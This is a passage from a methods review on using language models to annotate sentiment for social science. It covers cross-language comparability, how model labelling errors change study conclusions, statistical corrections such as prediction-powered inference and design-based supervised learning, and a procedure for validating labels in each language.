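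Native writers may also express feelings in ways that translations from English don't contain. Xu and Hu cite research in which Chinese patients tended to describe depression through bodily symptoms, while North Americans described psychological ones. Their Chinese test posts were translated from English, so they would contain few descriptions of bodily symptoms. Translation can also shift sentiment slightly, as *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) found for Italian fiction translated into English, so a small difference in scores between parallel texts is not necessarily an error by the scoring model.

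Researchers can at least remove bad items from a parallel set. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, studied translated exam questions that about 100 language models had answered. They put the languages on a common scale using the questions whose difficulty changed least between languages, then looked for others that had become unexpectedly easy or hard. The instability in difficulty came from particular questions, not from a language as a whole. The same procedure would probably catch sentiment items such as the hotel review whose compliment was lost in the Japanese translation.

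*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) recommends native texts that serve similar purposes in each society over translations of the same sentences. A sentiment study might use passengers' complaints about late trains in each country. Such texts include the slang and irony that translations lack, but their true sentiment may differ between languages, so a model's scores in one language cannot be used to check its scores in another. Each language therefore needs its own human coders, who must all apply the same standard.

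*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) checked whether two groups of raters were equally strict. One group rated model-written explanations for English and Chinese, the other for English and Spanish, and both rated the same 12 English items. Their average ratings were 1.36 and 1.31, so there was no sign that one group was stricter. With so few items, the margin of error for the difference ran from −0.19 to 0.29, and the check could have missed a moderate difference. Teams labelling Hausa and English tweets could have both groups of coders label a larger shared set of English tweets, provided the Hausa coders read English well. Bilingual coders who label some texts in both languages would give a more direct test, because a coder may be strict in one language and lenient in the other.

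When a researcher has only native texts, comparing texts about the same events can help. Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, propose this for comparing social media platforms, where the same problem arises. They chose 15 British budget events in advance and plan to compare posts about the same event within the same 48 hours or two weeks. They plan to score the posts with two different classifiers and treat a difference between platforms as real non-equivalence only if both classifiers show it. In their simulation, in which each platform distorted sentiment in its own way, averaging the uncorrected scores across platforms gave the wrong sign on nearly a quarter of days. Correcting for each platform's distortion reduced this to fewer than one day in sixty.

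The simulation used a single set of invented distortions, and the correction relied on knowing them exactly, so the gain in a real study would probably be smaller. Events are also a weaker anchor for comparing languages than for comparing platforms. A British budget may anger English speakers in Britain and leave French speakers indifferent, and this real difference in opinion would look like a model error.

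## How do labelling errors change a study's conclusions, and how can they be corrected?

Readers of a study usually see its conclusion, such as that one newspaper is more negative than another, and rarely the individual labels. As in the comparisons between languages, labelling errors can hide a real difference between two groups if the error rates are equal, or create a false one if the rates differ.

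### The same hypotheses with human and model labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including the tone of political advertisements, stance, hate speech and the topics of survey answers. Eighteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

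The team then split each dataset into pairs of groups and tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group than the other. One hypothesis was that British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About half of the hypotheses grouped texts using information that came with them, such as the author's party or gender, and the rest grouped them by keyword, by length or at random.

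For each hypothesis, the researchers ran a logistic regression on the human labels and another on each set of model labels. They counted a false positive when only the model labels showed a significant difference, a missed effect when only the human labels did, and a reversed effect when both did but in opposite directions.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
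|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest did little better than random labels. Random labels rarely produced false positives, because noise affects both groups alike. The models' false positive rate of 26% or more therefore suggests that their errors were related to the groups. For instance, a model that reacts to the word "Trump" will label texts with and without it differently.

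Even when both sets of labels showed a significant difference in the same direction, the models' estimates of its size were off by 41 to 77% on average.

Some of these wrong conclusions come from results near the threshold for statistical significance. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a missed effect, although the two estimates may be nearly the same. They found that the two estimates differed significantly in 61% of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions, so the other 39% could be due to chance. A second team of human coders would also have changed some conclusions, but Baumann and colleagues could not measure how many because they removed texts on which coders disagreed.

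The two tasks closest to sentiment annotation were about average or slightly better. For the tone of political advertisements by US Senate candidates (positive, neutral or negative), the risk ranged from 18 to 31% across models, with GPT-4o at 25%. For emotions in Reddit comments, it was 31% with GPT-4o and about 60% with the smallest models. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. Increasing model size alone brought diminishing returns, and going from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family lowered the risk by only 5 percentage points.

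### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find which factors were associated with wrong conclusions. Together, the factors explained only 15% of the total variation, so it is hard to predict which particular conclusions will be wrong. Of the explained variation, 57% was due to whether the human labels showed a significant difference, 21% to the task, 10% to the distance from the significance threshold and 8% to the F1 score. Whether the prompt was brief or detailed, and whether it included worked examples, accounted for about 0.1%.

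Prompt wording can still matter despite its tiny share in the regression. The regression held the F1 score constant, so any benefit of a better prompt that came through accuracy was counted towards the F1 score. The best and worst prompts for the same model and task differed by more than 10 F1 points on average, which fits the earlier evidence that rewording changes many labels. A researcher who could choose freely among the models and prompts could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and hidden 98% of the real differences. With only the seven strongest models, the figures were still 70% and 68%.

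The term "LLM hacking" in the title covers both deliberate and accidental errors of this kind. It is modelled on "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model, the prompt and the planned tests before the analysis, and reporting every combination tried.

A high F1 score offers limited protection against wrong conclusions. In a task on whether children's essays mentioned being a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between the human coders did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion, and passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee a correct one. The p-value is a more useful warning sign, because error rates approached 70% when it was close to 0.05.

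### Mostly English texts

Nearly all the texts in this study were in English. The party manifestos from other countries were English translations, and one small sample of tweets included some in other languages. The paper gives no results by language, and none of its hypotheses compares languages. The team also reviewed 93 papers on labelling with language models, and about three quarters of them used only English texts. Of the 85 that recommended using the models, 48 did not call for validation.

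The risk of wrong conclusions is probably higher in languages with little training data, because models tend to have lower F1 scores in them and wrong conclusions were generally more common where F1 was lower. Comparisons between languages are probably the most at risk, because a model's error rates are likely to differ more between Hausa and English than between two groups of English tweets. In the closest test, by Yeste and Rosso (described earlier), simple counts of a classifier's labels detected only about half of the clear differences between nine languages. That test used encoders on English translations, so nobody yet knows how often a prompted model that reads Hausa or Yoruba posts directly would lead to wrong conclusions.

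### Prediction-powered inference

A researcher can correct a study's averages with a small number of human labels. One way, shown in the previous section, is to add the average difference between the coders' and the model's labels to the model's result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this old idea from survey research and also gives a valid margin of error, however inaccurate the model is.

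1. The model labels the whole collection.
2. The researcher draws a random sample of texts, and human coders label it without seeing the model's labels.
3. For each text in the sample, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the human label. The average of these differences estimates the model's bias.
4. The researcher adds this average to the model's average for all the other texts.

The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the truth, combines the uncertainty of steps 3 and 4:

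standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of human labels + variance of the model's labels / number of other texts)

In the low-resource language from the previous section, 30% of the texts are negative, and the model correctly identifies 60% of them but wrongly labels 5% of the rest as negative. The model labels 10,000 posts, and native speakers label 400 more from the same collection. If negative counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the model's labels average 0.215.

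The difference between the human and the model label is +1 for the negative posts that the model misses (12% of all posts) and −1 for those it wrongly flags (3.5%). Otherwise it is 0. The average difference is 0.12 − 0.035, or 0.085, so the corrected estimate is 0.215 + 0.085, or 0.30. The variance of the differences is 0.155 − 0.085², or 0.148, and the variance of the model's labels is 0.215 × 0.785, or 0.169. The standard error is therefore

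√(0.148/400 + 0.169/10,000) = 0.020

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 26% to 34%. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.21/400), or 0.023. In English, where the model catches 85% of the negative texts and wrongly labels 10% of the rest as negative, the differences between its labels and the human labels vary less, and the standard error is 0.0175.

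Without a model, the researcher would need about 540 human labels in the low-resource language and 680 in English to reach the same precision. The 10,000 model labels therefore add as much precision as about 140 more human labels in the low-resource language and 280 more in English. More model labels would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 differences. Even with an unlimited number of model-labelled posts, the estimate for the low-resource language would be only as precise as one based on about 570 human labels.

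#### Giving the model less weight

If the model is bad enough, adding its labels makes the estimate worse than one based on the human labels alone. A refined version of the method multiplies every model label by a number λ (lambda) in both steps of the calculation. Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no larger than that of an estimate based on the human labels alone.

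The next table shows the calculation for the two languages and for a weaker model. Each case has 400 human labels and 10,000 model labels, and 30% of the texts are negative.

| The model's performance | Value of 400 human labels with λ = 1 | Best λ | Value with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: catches 85%, wrongly flags 10% | 680 | 0.69 | 830 |
| Low-resource language: catches 60%, wrongly flags 5% | 540 | 0.66 | 630 |
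| Weaker model: catches 40%, wrongly flags 10% | 340 | 0.39 | 450 |

The weaker model still labels about 75% of the texts correctly, but using its labels at full weight wastes 60 of the 400 human labels. Using the best weight λ saves about 50. A researcher has to estimate λ from the same small sample, so the real gains will be slightly smaller.

The method also works for averages on a scale from −1 to +1 or from 1 to 7, and for medians and regression coefficients. In its basic form, it assumes that the researcher did not use the labelled texts to develop the model or the prompt, and that these texts come from the same population as the rest.

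### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want a regression as well as an average, for instance to find out whether women's posts are more negative than men's after allowing for age and region. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed a method for such regressions, design-based supervised learning (DSL), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*.

1. The model labels every text.
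2. The researcher chooses a sample for expert coders and records each text's chance of selection, which must be above zero for every text. If 400 of 10,000 texts are drawn at random, the chance is 0.04.
3. The researcher divides the texts into several parts, usually five. For each part, a separate statistical program learns from the expert labels in the other parts to predict the expert label, using the model's label and any other information about the text.
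4. Each text gets an adjusted value. For a text that no expert has read, this is the prediction. For one that an expert has read, it is the prediction plus the expert's correction divided by the chance of selection.
5. The researcher runs the regression on the adjusted values.

In the low-resource example, 84% of the posts that the model flags are negative, so a flagged post that no coder has read gets the value 0.84. If a coder reads a flagged post and finds that it is not negative, its value is 0.84 − 0.84/0.04, or about −20. The correction is this large because each post the coders read represents 25 posts in the collection. The average over all posts is correct, but a value of −20 is meaningless as a label for a single post, so DSL can't be used to pick out individual posts, such as those a moderator should remove.

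The prediction in step 3 serves much the same purpose as λ, because the program learns to give the model's labels little or no weight when they carry little information.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. The team then used an open model, Flan-UL2, and 100 expert labels per dataset to estimate how common each label was in real English-language datasets. The table shows four of these datasets. Typical error is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

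| Task | Model's accuracy | Intervals containing the truth, uncorrected | Intervals containing the truth, DSL | Typical error: uncorrected | Typical error: experts only | Typical error: DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 1% | 96% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 67% | 94% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 57% | 0% | 95% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 17% | 94% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

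For emotion, the task closest to sentiment, the uncorrected labels gave the smallest typical error, because the model's bias was small and 100 expert labels were too few for a precise correction. But a researcher could not have known this without the expert labels, and the confidence intervals from the uncorrected labels were still too narrow. On the two tasks that the model labelled least accurately, DSL was hardly more precise than the expert labels alone. In a language where the model labels text inaccurately, DSL is therefore likely to give valid results but save little human work.

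DSL needs the whole collection at the start, so it does not suit a study that keeps gathering posts after the coders have finished. It also treats the expert labels as correct, so if the Twi coders mark a playful "tweaa" as an insult, DSL will reproduce that mistake in the result.

### Confidence-driven inference

In both methods, coders usually read a random sample, which includes many texts that the model has labelled correctly and that teach the researcher little. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) send coders more of the texts that the model is likely to have mislabelled.

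1. The model labels each text and then, in reply to a second prompt, gives the probability that its label is correct.
2. Coders label a first batch of texts. A separate program learns from this batch how the stated probability relates to the model's actual errors.
3. The researcher draws further texts, giving those with a higher predicted error a higher chance of selection, and updates the program after every 50 to 100 texts.
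4. The final estimate divides each human correction by the text's chance of selection, as in DSL, and gives the model's labels the weight λ that makes the estimate most precise.

The fourth step prevents the uneven sampling from distorting the result, a safeguard that is missing when coders simply check the doubtful posts.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on English texts, estimating five quantities about politeness, stance and political bias. With 500 human labels, its estimates were as precise as those from 650 to about 2,100 human labels alone, depending on the quantity. Combining a random sample of human-labelled texts with the model's labels at full weight (λ = 1) did worse than using human labels alone for two of the five quantities.

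The stance task shows that agreement with coders is not enough to ensure a correct conclusion. Coders had labelled each news headline as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral towards the view that global warming is a serious concern. The analysis tested whether headlines with words such as "expert" and "proven" were more likely to agree with that view. GPT-4o agreed with the coders better on this task than on the other two (kappa 0.57). But when the analysis used only GPT-4o's labels, the association was in the wrong direction, and none of the 100 confidence intervals contained the true value.

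The saving in human labels depends on whether the model's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this for sentiment in a low-resource language. If a model confidently misread "sawa tu" as a neutral "fine", coders would be given fewer of the messages they most need to read. The estimate would still be valid, but its confidence interval would be wider. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that the method can mislead when researchers do not fully control which texts get human labels, and give low-resource languages as an example. If the only available Hausa coder skips posts in an unfamiliar dialect, the recorded probabilities of selecting posts for labelling are wrong.

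The choice of sampling method may make little difference. Baumann and colleagues compared random sampling with two methods that favour texts whose labels are uncertain, one of them from Gligorić and colleagues, and found only minor differences. For a team checking its first low-resource language, a plain random sample is easier to carry out and explain.

### Do the corrections miss too many real effects?

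Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30 to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels lowered it to about 10%. The confidence-driven method reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered the rate sharply.

However, the corrected analyses missed or reversed real effects much more often than analyses of the uncorrected mix of human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects. A critic could reasonably conclude that corrections add complexity and make studies miss real effects.

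The low-resource example can be used to calculate how much the uncorrected analysis improves the chance of detecting a real difference, and how often it reports a false one. Suppose a researcher compares two newspapers in that language, with 10,000 model labels and 400 human labels for each. In one case, 30% of the first newspaper's articles and 35% of the second's are negative, and the model makes errors at the same rates in both. In the other case, 30% of articles are negative in both newspapers, but the model identifies 60% of the negative articles in the first and only 50% in the second, perhaps because the second uses more dialect. The table shows how often the study would report a significant difference in each case.

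| | Model labels only | Prediction-powered inference | 400 human labels per newspaper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference of 5 points | nearly always | 42% | 33% |
| No difference, uneven errors | nearly always | 5% | 5% |

Using the model labels alone, a researcher detects the real difference almost every time but detects the false one just as often, so the result can't show which differences are real. With the correction, the researcher misses the real difference more than half the time, because 400 human labels per newspaper are too few to detect a 5-point difference. The remedy is to collect more human labels. Baumann and colleagues describe the extra missed effects as an inherent statistical trade-off, not a failure of the methods.

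Human labels alone did best, even though in theory a correction with a well-chosen λ is guaranteed to be no less precise. That guarantee holds for large samples, and many of the tests were small. Some labels were also very rare because the team had split tasks with up to 48 categories into yes-or-no questions, and both correction methods needed fallback settings when the calculations failed. Sentiment classes are seldom that rare, so the corrections would probably do better in a sentiment study, though this is untested.

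Baumann and colleagues suggest combining human and model labels without a correction in studies where missing a real effect is the greater danger, such as replications. That advice is risky for comparisons between languages, because error rates often differ from one language to another.

### Validating the labels in each language

All of the corrections require human labels from the study's own texts. In *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, Bunt, Goddard and colleagues labelled 1,500 texts by hand for each of three English tasks, including identifying harm in complaints to British hospitals. They used a third of the texts to improve the prompts for GPT-4o and tested the final prompts on the other two thirds.

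The separation matters because the highest score among several prompts is partly due to luck. If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 75% and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 82% on a sample of 100 texts. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the overestimate is smaller, but measuring it requires fresh texts.

A study of sentiment in several languages could adapt the procedure as follows and carry it out separately for each language.

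1. **Draw a random sample of native texts.** The sample should come from the collection itself and cover the whole period and every platform. Translated English posts are no substitute. The researcher records each text's chance of selection.
2. **Have native speakers label it.** At least three coders label each text independently, with the same written definitions in every language and without seeing the model's labels. The study reports how well they agreed. If it compares languages, bilingual coders or a shared set of texts should check that the teams apply the same standard.
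3. **Choose the model and prompt on one third of the sample.** The researcher then fixes the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the rule for unusable answers. If a company retires the model halfway through the study, the new version needs its own check.
4. **Calculate error rates on the other two thirds.** A table of human labels against model labels for each class shows, for example, how many positive posts the model calls neutral.
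5. **Correct the result and publish both versions.** The study reports the uncorrected and corrected estimates with their confidence intervals, along with every model and prompt that the researcher tried.

A larger sample in step 4 gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.75, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / number of labels).

| Human labels in the test sample | Margin for accuracy | Margin for the share of positive texts recognised |
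|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points | 19 points |
| 200 | 6.0 points | 13 points |
| 400 | 4.2 points | 9.5 points |
| 800 | 3.0 points | 6.7 points |

The last column assumes that a fifth of the texts are positive and that the model recognises 75% of them. With 100 labels, the estimate of that 75% rests on only 20 positive texts, which is enough to identify a very poor model but not to tell whether the model recognises 60% or 85% of positive texts. Coders can label extra texts from a rare class if the researcher gives each one a correspondingly smaller weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with a free R package for planning the number of human labels, although its case studies use biological and medical data.

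The same number of human labels gives a less precise estimate in a language where the model's errors vary more. In the worked example, the low-resource language needs about 510 human labels to match the precision that 400 give in English. A larger share of a fixed budget should therefore go to the languages that the model labels worst, where coders are often hardest to find. If a pilot shows that the model's labels would save almost no human work in one of these languages, the researcher can leave the model out and report the coders' average with its wider confidence interval.
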